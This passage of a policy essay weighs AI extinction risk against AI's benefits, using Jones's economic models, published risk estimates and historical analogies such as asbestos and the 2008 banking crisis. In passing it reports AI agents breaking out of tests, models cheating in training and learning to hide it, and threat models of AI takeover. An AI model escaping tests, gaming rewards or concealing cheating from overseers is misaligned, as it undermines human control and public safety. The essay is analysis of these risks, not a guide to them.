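The solution is for society to keep running the AI as long as v is less than g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, and to stop once they are equal. Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while average consumption was about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. Suppose AI produces 10 per cent growth a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so society should start. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off.

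How long society should continue depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. It measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Doubling your consumption halves the value of another dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The value of life relative to money therefore rises as people get richer, and it rises faster when γ is high.

With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. The same facts about AI can therefore justify taking a large risk or only a small one, depending on how much people value extra wealth when they are already comfortable.

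### The cut-off risks

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when society adopts the AI. The best policy is to adopt it if the risk is below a cut-off equal to 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

When γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones assumes 2 per cent growth without AI and an effective discount rate of 2 per cent a year, half of it from the yearly chance of dying. Total welfare over all future years is then 325 without AI and about 342 with 10 per cent growth, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/342, or about 5 per cent. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would raise the total only to 350, for a cut-off of 7 per cent.

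Jones then finds that the answer changes completely if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Extra wealth adds little to the well-being of people who are already near its upper limit, but a longer life gives them more years at that level. As Jones says, deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are "in the same units". The effect is even stronger when society discounts the future very little. The cut-off then falls towards zero if AI brings no medical progress, because so much is at stake, but it can exceed 90 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because a great many future people would enjoy the longer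 lives.

On these numbers, people who want fast development have a much better argument from medicine than from economic growth. But doubling the human lifespan is a very large assumption, and the argument also depends on the cures requiring the dangerous AI. If weaker, safer models could find many of the cures, the extra benefit from taking the risk would be smaller.

A risk below Jones's cut-offs may still not be worth taking, for two further reasons. First, he compares using the AI with never using it, and he notes that society might do better to wait until someone has made it safer. A 10 per cent risk could be below the cut-off but still foolish to take this year if it would fall to 2 per cent in three years. Second, he counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think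 extinction is worse, which is the reason for treating ruin as a separate category, and he accepts that their view could justify lower cut-offs.

Jones's model doesn't account for some people imposing the risk on others. Jones does observe that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption. People therefore differ in how much risk they would accept, and a company that decides to go ahead applies its own limit to everybody.

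### What safety is worth

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI despite its dangers and works out how much to spend on reducing them. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

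How much of this amount society should spend depends on whether the spending reduces the risk. In the model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: how effective spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people's remaining lives are worth. Jones's cautious first guess is that 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives safety spending of 1.8 per cent of consumption.

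Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. He assumes a 1 per cent risk over a decade. He also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP, though in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could hardly reduce it.

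In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points to the "huge uncertainty" about these inputs but praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. The effectiveness of spending is probably the weakest input, because it is even harder to estimate than the danger.

Economist Li Gan makes the same point about safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), noting that nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Jones's figures are better read as a reason to spend substantially than as a guide to exactly how much.

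### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a loss by its probability can lead to absurd results when the loss is big enough. Suppose AI threatened ten trillion people who might be born later, as well as everyone alive today. A measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all would save 10,000 lives on average, so it would rank above a measure certain to save 9,000 people today. Anyone could then justify almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough loss, however strong the evidence that it won't happen.

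Jones's spending model avoids this because it counts only people already alive. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent and his other assumptions stayed the same, the best amount to spend would be zero. So someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can accept all his reasoning and still conclude that nothing should be spent.

The objection also applies to promises of vast gains. When γ is 1 or less, the benefit of wealth has no upper limit, and in Jones's model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, as most people probably would. Someone who dismisses remote catastrophes as fantasy should be equally wary of gambles justified by the prospect of endless riches.

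### Where the probabilities come from

Few of the people who worry most about AI think the risk is tiny. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also calls it "very foolish" to assume the risk is as low as 1 per cent, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* shows that the presenter suggested the figure to him while asking about an Anthropic researcher's prediction. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, had put the chance above 10 per cent, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Hinton's answer should therefore not be counted as a second, independent estimate.

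Christiano has estimated the chances of several different outcomes. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to a Gizmodo report cited in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 17 November he put the chance of a takeover in the following year at about 10 per cent. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* includes a higher figure, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year if nobody slows down. That is an estimate of capability, and an AI with that power might not use it.

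He explained his reasoning in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November. In the first, which Christiano and Wiblin have published as text, he said there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. He thought the odds would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the odds would be much better, because he did not expect companies to go that fast. The even-odds estimate is his closest to premise 1, which is about what happens without further governance. He said the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

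He changed his mind between September and November mainly because of the speed of AI progress. Infobae reports that he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year earlier, AI had completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and by November it completed about 40 per cent. He also thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds. These are good reasons to expect more capable AI soon, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would try to seize power, or succeed.

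Christiano acknowledged this weakness, telling the audience that any number was a subjective opinion because there was no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to compare. Some of the better evidence is also private. He said three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

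Surveys include more people but have the same problem. Jones cites one by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5 per cent when the question asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10 per cent when the question asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. The averages were above 10 per cent for both. The second outcome is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers. The researchers also answered in 2023, long before this year's incidents. Not all experts are so worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey paper, cites an estimate below 1 per cent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field.

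Two writers in Breakthrough Journal distrust the whole exercise. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but they spent years examining predictions of environmental doom and learned to be suspicious of precise-looking numbers whose assumptions nobody had checked. They point out that every prominent incident, including the Hugging Face break-in, happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in released products with reasonable safeguards.

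Christiano and the journal agree that training rewards models for high scores, and that a model which gets away with cheating learns to cheat. The journal concludes that developers should fix the training and keep the safeguards on. Christiano doubts the fixes will last, because models punished for cheating sometimes learn to hide it better. They disagree about whether known methods will keep working as models become more capable, and neither the incidents nor the surveys settle that.

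We still shouldn't ignore the probabilities, since a government that lets a training run proceed is treating the risk as acceptable. Jones's cut-offs help because judging whether extinction is more likely than, say, 5 per cent is easier than estimating exactly how likely it is. Even that may be too hard, and the cut-offs vary enormously. But premise 1 is only that AI *could* cause an irrecoverable loss, and to reject it one would have to show that the chance is negligible. The doubts about Christiano's numbers don't show that, though they do make it unwise to base a drastic policy on his numbers alone.

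Judged by the same figures, a policy that sounds cautious can allow a lot of risk. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each frontier company to a fixed existential risk per month, such as 1 per cent. That adds up to about 11 per cent over a year for one company alone, more than double Jones's cut-off for someone with a γ of 2 who expects fast growth but not longer lives. For development at full speed, the group uses an illustrative 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over eighteen months, which is a judgement like Christiano's rather than a measurement.

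### Harms that have already happened

Unlike extinction, everyday harms leave records. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Wray cites, counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The count shows that people are reporting a substantial and growing number of failures, but not that AI is becoming more dangerous to use, because people also used it more and journalists paid it more attention. If use doubled that year, incidents per use fell.

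A simple total of incidents also counts a death and an embarrassing chatbot reply the same, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported. It is even less useful for estimating the risk of ruin, because a society that has never lost control of an AI will have no such incident in its records, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

Many critics think these known harms should come first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 Guardian report in which an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger AI already poses. Breakthrough Journal complains that fear of rogue machines has taken time and attention from the ways people might misuse AI. According to Antena 3, AI researcher and author Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation seriously but sees no credible scenario for near-term extinction.

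Those who would address AI's present harms first have a strong case where remedies are cheap and well understood. People are already being harmed, and a legislature can check afterwards whether its law helped them. A ban on superintelligence would not help a woman whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her.

The usual reply is that a society can correct its mistakes about everyday harms but would get no second chance after ruin. This is a good reason to start work on the larger danger before finishing with the smaller ones, but not to neglect the smaller ones, especially as some measures, such as better security and incident reporting, help with both. People who object to imposed losses also can't reserve the phrase "too high to bear" for the end of the world. The five residents downstream never agreed to die either, and their loss would be no smaller if the rest of the island prospered.

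## Whether governing AI can be left for later

According to Premise 2, the chance to prevent grave losses from AI shrinks with time. If it doesn't, the senator considering the testing bill can vote against it this year and help pass a better one in 2030.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why stepping in later is often difficult. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

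In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about those problems, but the car has what Collingridge called entrenchment, meaning that so much else depends on it that changing it requires changing many other things too.

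Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, but he did not conclude that regulators must always fail. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers who cite the dilemma neglect his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The frontier AI industry does nearly the opposite, since a handful of companies train similar models in ever larger data centres.

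Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that someone who can't predict anything can't know how much to spend, because the mistakes might be trivial. He also thinks the dilemma leaves out the most common situation, in which people can predict some of a technology's effects with some reliability.

AI seems to be in that situation. Researchers had described AI systems breaking out of their tests long before OpenAI's agents did it in July. Legislators don't know how likely the worst outcomes are, but they have a much better idea of what to look for than anyone had with cars in 1908. The other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of controlling a technology late, may be worse for AI than for cars. Controlling cars late was slow and expensive, but governments eventually took the lead out of petrol. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never regain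 it.

### What closes the window

Lock-in is a state in which earlier choices have become very hard or impossible to reverse. The difference matters because if reversal is only hard, legislators can still act late, though with more difficulty. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain why governments find AI so hard to govern. Several of their reasons are also forms of lock-in.

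The most visible kind of lock-in is sunk investment. Chatham House cites industry estimates from early this year that the biggest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Investors who have spent that much will fight any rule that might make their data centres worthless. Most proposed rules wouldn't do that, because a data centre built to train new models can also run existing ones for hospitals and banks. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so companies must keep deciding whether to invest again. A government can therefore reverse this kind of lock-in, though it may have to pay compensation.

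Most workplaces still depend only modestly on AI, but that dependence will be harder to undo once firms have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work without it. Reversing it could then take many years, as it would with dependence on cars. However, firms depend on models that companies have already released, so a country could use today's models for everything and still forbid a company to train a more dangerous one.

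Lobbying is a third mechanism, and it makes late rules harder to pass. The technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Regulators have much less money than the companies they oversee. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which according to Chatham House is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Many agencies can't test a frontier model themselves and rely on what its developer chooses to tell them. Still, companies with plenty of money can lose, as Microsoft and Meta did over the ten-year moratorium.

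A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission. Once strangers have downloaded copies, no court can collect them all. A law can punish websites that host the weights, but it can't make the weights secret again. The company can still withhold its next model, but if the published one could help an amateur make a deadly virus, that help would be available permanently. A rule requiring tests before publication is useless for models that are already out.

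Automated AI research would end the opportunity to govern AI by making it advance too quickly for lawmakers. If models designed their successors, AI might change more between two elections than it has in the past decade, while Congress would take as long as ever to pass a bill. People could stop the process as long as they controlled the computers, but it might later become irreversible.

Automation would also remove a check on the companies. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that AI researchers have influence because companies need them, and that they will lose most of it once AI can do their work. They suggested that researchers might form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. Anthropic lost a researcher when Jacob Coxon resigned, but a company with automated research would have fewer researchers to lose.

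### Asbestos and the banks

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* examines when people first warned of various hazards and how others responded. Its account of asbestos starts in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust had harmed people who breathed it. Under the microscope, the dust particles were "sharp" and "glass-like". Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, and the European Union followed in 1999. The United States banned its remaining uses only in 2024, a delay that Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* blames on a poor process for getting rid of deadly products.

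Many warnings came in between. In 1906 a French report described 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, quotes Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories in Britain, who wrote in 1934 that people had "badly missed" opportunities to prevent the disease. *Asbestos and disease* (2024), a review of the medical literature, finds that leading journals and textbooks were highlighting cancers and other serious effects by the late 1960s.

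*Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight* reports that Europe's asbestos imports peaked only in the mid-1970s and stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. It also cites an estimate that past exposure would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over 35 years. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, is most common 50 to 60 years after a country's imports peak, so a ban does little for people who have already breathed the dust. One surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 after exposure to dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under a London hospital.

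The long gap between Deane's report and the ban can make early officials look worse than they were. *Too little too late*, a history of Britain's first asbestos regulations, argues that there was no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s and that a few scattered remarks look like a clear warning only in hindsight. If that is right, Britain acted within a few years of getting good evidence, since the regulations date from 1931. But this doesn't excuse anyone who was still importing asbestos in 1975, by which time the evidence was strong and asbestos was widespread in buildings and pipes. Anyone who wants to wait for proof about AI should therefore explain why governments would act promptly once they had it.

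Late regulation worked better after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Assets lost more than $2 trillion in value as banks failed, and governments rescued many banks with public money. They then tightened the rules through the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III agreement, which sets how much capital banks must hold. Regulators now also score the world's most important banks, and those that score above a threshold automatically get closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

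Chatham House notes that people still dispute how successful the response to the financial crisis was, and that poorer countries hit by the crisis had little say in the new rules. Millions also lost homes or jobs. But the banking system recovered, and several of the institutions governments built or strengthened still operate. Governments could do this after the crisis because money could repair much of the damage, central banks already existed, and economists understood how losses spread from one bank to another.

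WannaCry, a cyberattack of May 2017, was a smaller case of the same kind. Within a day it had locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment in bitcoin. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Hackers had exploited a known software flaw, which would have been much cheaper to fix beforehand, but Britain could bear the loss and learn from it, and it later centralised its response to cyberattacks.

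Hacking by AI agents is likely to resemble the WannaCry ransomware attack, in that victims would notice it quickly and governments could tighten the rules afterwards. Slow or hidden damage from AI would be more like the harm from asbestos, and a ban might come decades too late for many people.

### The case for leaving it to our successors

Still, there is a good case for waiting. The people who regulate AI in ten years will know which of today's dangers were real, and decision theorists can put a value on that knowledge. People will probably be richer by then, and on Jones's account of risk, richer people have more reason to pay for safety. Regulators will also have better AI, which could look for flaws in other models, predict the effects of a proposed law and help draft it. Laws are hard to change once passed, so a clumsy statute passed this year may get in the way of a good one later.

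MacAskill had made a much more general case of this kind in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "We live during the hinge of history", a dangerous period that would decide humanity's future. MacAskill asked whether people who care about the long-term future should spend their money now or invest it for others to spend later. He calls a time more influential the more good a given sum can be expected to do if spent directly at that time. If later times are more influential, investing is better. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries.

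MacAskill's first argument against Parfit's claim is that a trillion trillion people could live after us if humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore think the chance that you are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million, whereas a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies them by about three. The case that AI makes our time so influential rests on informal arguments, which he doesn't think are nearly strong enough.

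He thinks it more likely that we are fooling ourselves, because events look more important when we are living through them. For example, Li Si, an adviser to the state of Qin in ancient China, urged his ruler to unify the country at once because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill's second argument is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 knew too little science to protect humanity from an asteroid and held moral views that most of us would now deplore, so he would have done better to leave his money to us. If the trend continues, we should also leave our money to later generations, who will know more than we do.

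Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit meant a time at which humanity might die out, but MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population, and therefore that humanity survives. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

The starting probability is also much higher if extinction is possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people alive now or in the future. Multiplying that by 10 per cent gives an overall chance of at least one in 77,000, which is small but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

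Mogensen has two objections to the argument from past trends. First, MacAskill mostly compares earlier people with us, which doesn't establish that influence has risen steadily through history. Second, earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, so it is odd to call the earlier ones less influential. MacAskill's view makes sense only if much of what earlier people did for later ones counts as investment, and Mogensen finds no clear line between investing and spending directly.

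The line between spending and investing is hard to draw for governments. An agency that trains AI testers and collects incident reports does some good immediately, but it also leaves later officials with experts and records, which makes its work look more like investing than spending. So even if MacAskill is right that our successors will be more influential, his argument supports building up resources for them to use, which Congress would not do by simply waiting.

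Congress needs to know whether it can do something about AI this year that it won't be able to do in 2030, not whether this is the most influential time in history. MacAskill's argument from population hardly bears on whether Congress can wait, and he grants that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential. By 2025 he and Moorhouse were urging people to prepare for advanced AI immediately.

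### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and scientific progress speeds up, perhaps to a century's worth in a decade. A sceptic might say that the only problem we then need to work on in advance is keeping control of superintelligence, because if we fail our other plans won't matter, and if we succeed the superintelligence can solve everything else.

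They partly agree. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, there is less reason to spend extra money now on searching by hand. They also think that work on nanotechnology and on ways of reshaping human preferences can mostly wait, because both will probably arrive late in the explosion. In their view, a problem should not wait if it meets any of these conditions:

- It will arise before AI is good enough to help with it.
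- The opportunity to deal with it will close before then.
- Early work can bring the help forward, improve it or change who receives it.

An attempt to seize power could meet the first condition. A president or a company head might use moderately capable AI to take over a country before superintelligence exists. That leader would then control the superintelligence once it was built, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

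Opportunities to govern AI can close early, partly because governments may need years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution. Superintelligence might not speed that up much. Early agreements also set precedents. For example, countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose China has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and gaining control of everything. It might prefer a guaranteed fifth of it, and the United States might agree rather than risk ending up with nothing. Once either country has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, almost every American would probably support a rule today against any small group using AI to take over the government, but people who later come close to having that power may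 change their minds.

As an example of the third condition, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs can't easily use the best models available to everyone else. If governments changed their security and purchasing rules now, officials would get good advice sooner when they needed it.

By this test, only some of the proposals before legislators are urgent. A duty to report incidents shouldn't wait, because nobody can later recover records that a company never kept. Hiring government testers shouldn't wait either, because building a competent team takes years. Rules on publishing the weights of dangerous models have to be in place before the weights are published. But Congress can set taxes on AI profits later, as long as companies still obey the tax law, and it would be foolish to write detailed safety standards now for products that nobody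 has designed.

The test identifies problems that need early work, but an early measure may still fail or do harm. The results also depend on how fast AI improves, since more of these problems can wait if progress is slow. Finally, the test assumes that people will be able to trust the better AI when it arrives, which is what Christiano and many other safety researchers are least confident about.

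Leaving a problem to our successors also fails if they end up dead or powerless, because they then can't use their greater knowledge. And waiting helps only if someone uses the time to study the problem and build the means to act on it. So premise 2 is true of some problems and false of others, and the senator could reasonably vote for reporting and testing now while leaving much of the detail for later.

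### Waiting for a crisis

Some people expect serious governance to come late, whether or not that is wise. Chatham House argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only when the costs of inaction are "too great to ignore". The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China won't let outsiders inspect confidential weights and training methods, so nobody could check that it was complying. A crisis might overcome this resistance. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had held up. Chatham House does not claim that a crisis is desirable.

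This forecast is about international agreements, and it seems much less true of national law. California passed its transparency law and the European Union passed its AI Act before any AI disaster.

A crisis does not guarantee an agreement either. Chatham House thinks a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer equally, people trust the experts in the field, and suitable institutions already exist. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements because governments blamed each other and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage, mainly to one company. The United States has so far responded to this year's incidents with a voluntary accord.

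Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that waiting for a disaster would be a serious mistake. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, he predicts that after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, "people will say, 'shut it down'" rather than settle for regulation, and the trillions of dollars invested in AI would be wasted. Even someone who cares only about the benefits of AI therefore has a reason to want safety rules early.

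In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that it is "almost always cheaper" to build guardrails before a disaster than to repair the damage. They write that if countries wait for a crisis before building serious international institutions, "we will already have failed." They propose an international AI agency, which willing countries could start without the rest.

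Asbestos and WannaCry both support the claim about cost, but people choose such examples because a disaster happened. A fair comparison, which Chesterman and Hall don't attempt, would also include guardrails built against disasters that never came. The claim is most plausible for cheap measures and for very large losses.

Chatham House also wants governments to prepare, so it disagrees with Russell, Chesterman and Hall mainly about what to attempt first. If governments really can't reach binding agreements, diplomats might do more good by funding safety institutes and agreeing in advance how to share information in an emergency. These preparations wouldn't help if the first real crisis were a permanent loss of control.

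When laws are made in a crisis, power moves to whoever can act quickly. In 2008 that meant central banks and finance ministries, and critics complained that the response entrenched unelected experts. Governments also tend to strengthen existing institutions because they have no time to design new ones. Countries that took no part in the negotiations get rules that others wrote. When nobody has prepared, responses can also differ greatly between countries. During the pandemic, Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, while China confined whole communities.

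Frightened legislators are also likely to focus on the disaster they have just seen. After a cyberattack by AI agents, Congress might pass strict rules on hacking tests and nothing on biological weapons. It would have little time to hear objections and might have little time to act at all. Chatham House warns that these opportunities to legislate close as attention moves elsewhere.

It therefore helps to have a sound bill ready. If Congress had already debated a testing law, perhaps with automatic thresholds like those for large banks, it could pass that law after a disaster instead of improvising one. But preparation also helps people with worse ideas. A politician who can't win support for a sweeping surveillance law in ordinary times can save the draft and propose it when people are afraid.

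## What early rules and slower development would cost

According to premise 3, the measures available now cause smaller losses than they avert, but they do cause some. A testing law makes companies hire lawyers and testers, and it may keep small firms out of the market. Slowing a training run adds no compliance work, but if advanced AI is going to cure diseases, some patients will die because the cures arrive later.

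Rules create compliance work and keep some start-ups from forming, while slowing AI delays cures. The senator with the testing bill should count these effects separately, because a disclosure law may create some compliance work or deter some start-ups but hardly delay cures.

### What rules cost

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines state AI laws in terms of opportunity cost, the benefit of the best alternative people give up. In the short run, a rule's cost is what the government spends to administer it plus the output that companies lose. In the long run, the cost also includes products that are never made because of the rule. A firm that spends part of a limited research budget on compliance has to drop a project. If that project would have produced a medical tool, nobody complains about the loss because the tool never existed.

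Cato contrasts Colorado with Utah, the first two states to regulate AI models. Colorado's law required companies to identify and reduce potential harms before they occurred. Governor Jared Polis and dozens of local start-ups and small businesses worried that it would deter the industry. Utah mostly clarified how existing law covers AI in licensed professions and let companies apply for relief from particular rules while trying something new. Cato prefers Utah's approach, on the principle that a law's costs rise with the number of AI uses it affects.

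This is a sensible way to think about regulation, but it doesn't show how large the costs are. Cato cites projections from Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world GDP by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years. Those projections cover everything AI might add, and a state law would prevent only a fraction of it. The benefits of rules are also easy to overlook. A woman who gets a job because a law kept a biased algorithm from rejecting her will probably never know that the law helped.

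The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that counted the state bills, has tried to estimate the costs. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption, a national law that displaces state ones, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster.

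The figure depends on a chain of reasoning in which state laws slow the adoption of AI, slower adoption holds back productivity, and lower productivity reduces tax receipts. It has little to do with what companies spend on compliance. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and the effects it assumed must be large. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents of every dollar the economy produces, so $561 billion in tax implies more than $3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1 per cent of everything the United States will produce over the decade. AI might well add that much, but it is harder to believe that state laws would prevent it when so many of them concern fake nude images and campaign advertisements.

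A gain to the federal budget also doesn't account for any harm that the state laws prevent. Wagener's estimate is an argument against fifty sets of rules, so someone could accept it in full and still support a single national testing law.

### Who can afford to comply

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, attacked Amodei's latest call for legislation as soon as it appeared on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that rules for frontier companies favor firms with large legal teams, which can write the rules and then shut everyone else out. He also said that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI with human interests but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

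Regulation can protect incumbents, but the risk depends on whom a law covers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Utah's failed bill had the same threshold. A typical start-up would be exempt from both. The burden would fall on a company about to join the leaders, but that company already needs an enormous sum for chips, so the cost of a compliance department is unlikely to stop it.

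Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. A regulator who approves a dangerous model will take the blame when it hurts people, but will probably hear little about blocking a safe one, because people don't know it would have helped them. This gives regulators a reason to be too strict, which matters more when a law gives them more discretion.

A rule may also target the wrong thing. Dean Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, yet considers most current proposals for governing it premature. He prefers layers of technical defences and private governance to heavy regulation that might lock in poor results. If Congress prescribed today's safety tests in detail, companies might still have to run them in 2030, long after they had stopped revealing anything. People who can test frontier models are scarce,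 so a law that wasted their time could make AI more dangerous as well as more expensive.

### What happened in other industries

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show much about their effect on innovation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, turns to research on environmental rules. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental regulation pushes companies to find improvements, which can offset some or all of the cost of complying. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation could lead to innovation in cleaner technologies.

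Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The review doesn't support a claim that strong, because showing that rules cost little doesn't show that they brought a benefit. The innovation it describes is also the type that the rules demanded. By analogy, AI safety laws might lead to better testing and security without producing any new medicines, which would satisfy the laws' supporters but not Cato.

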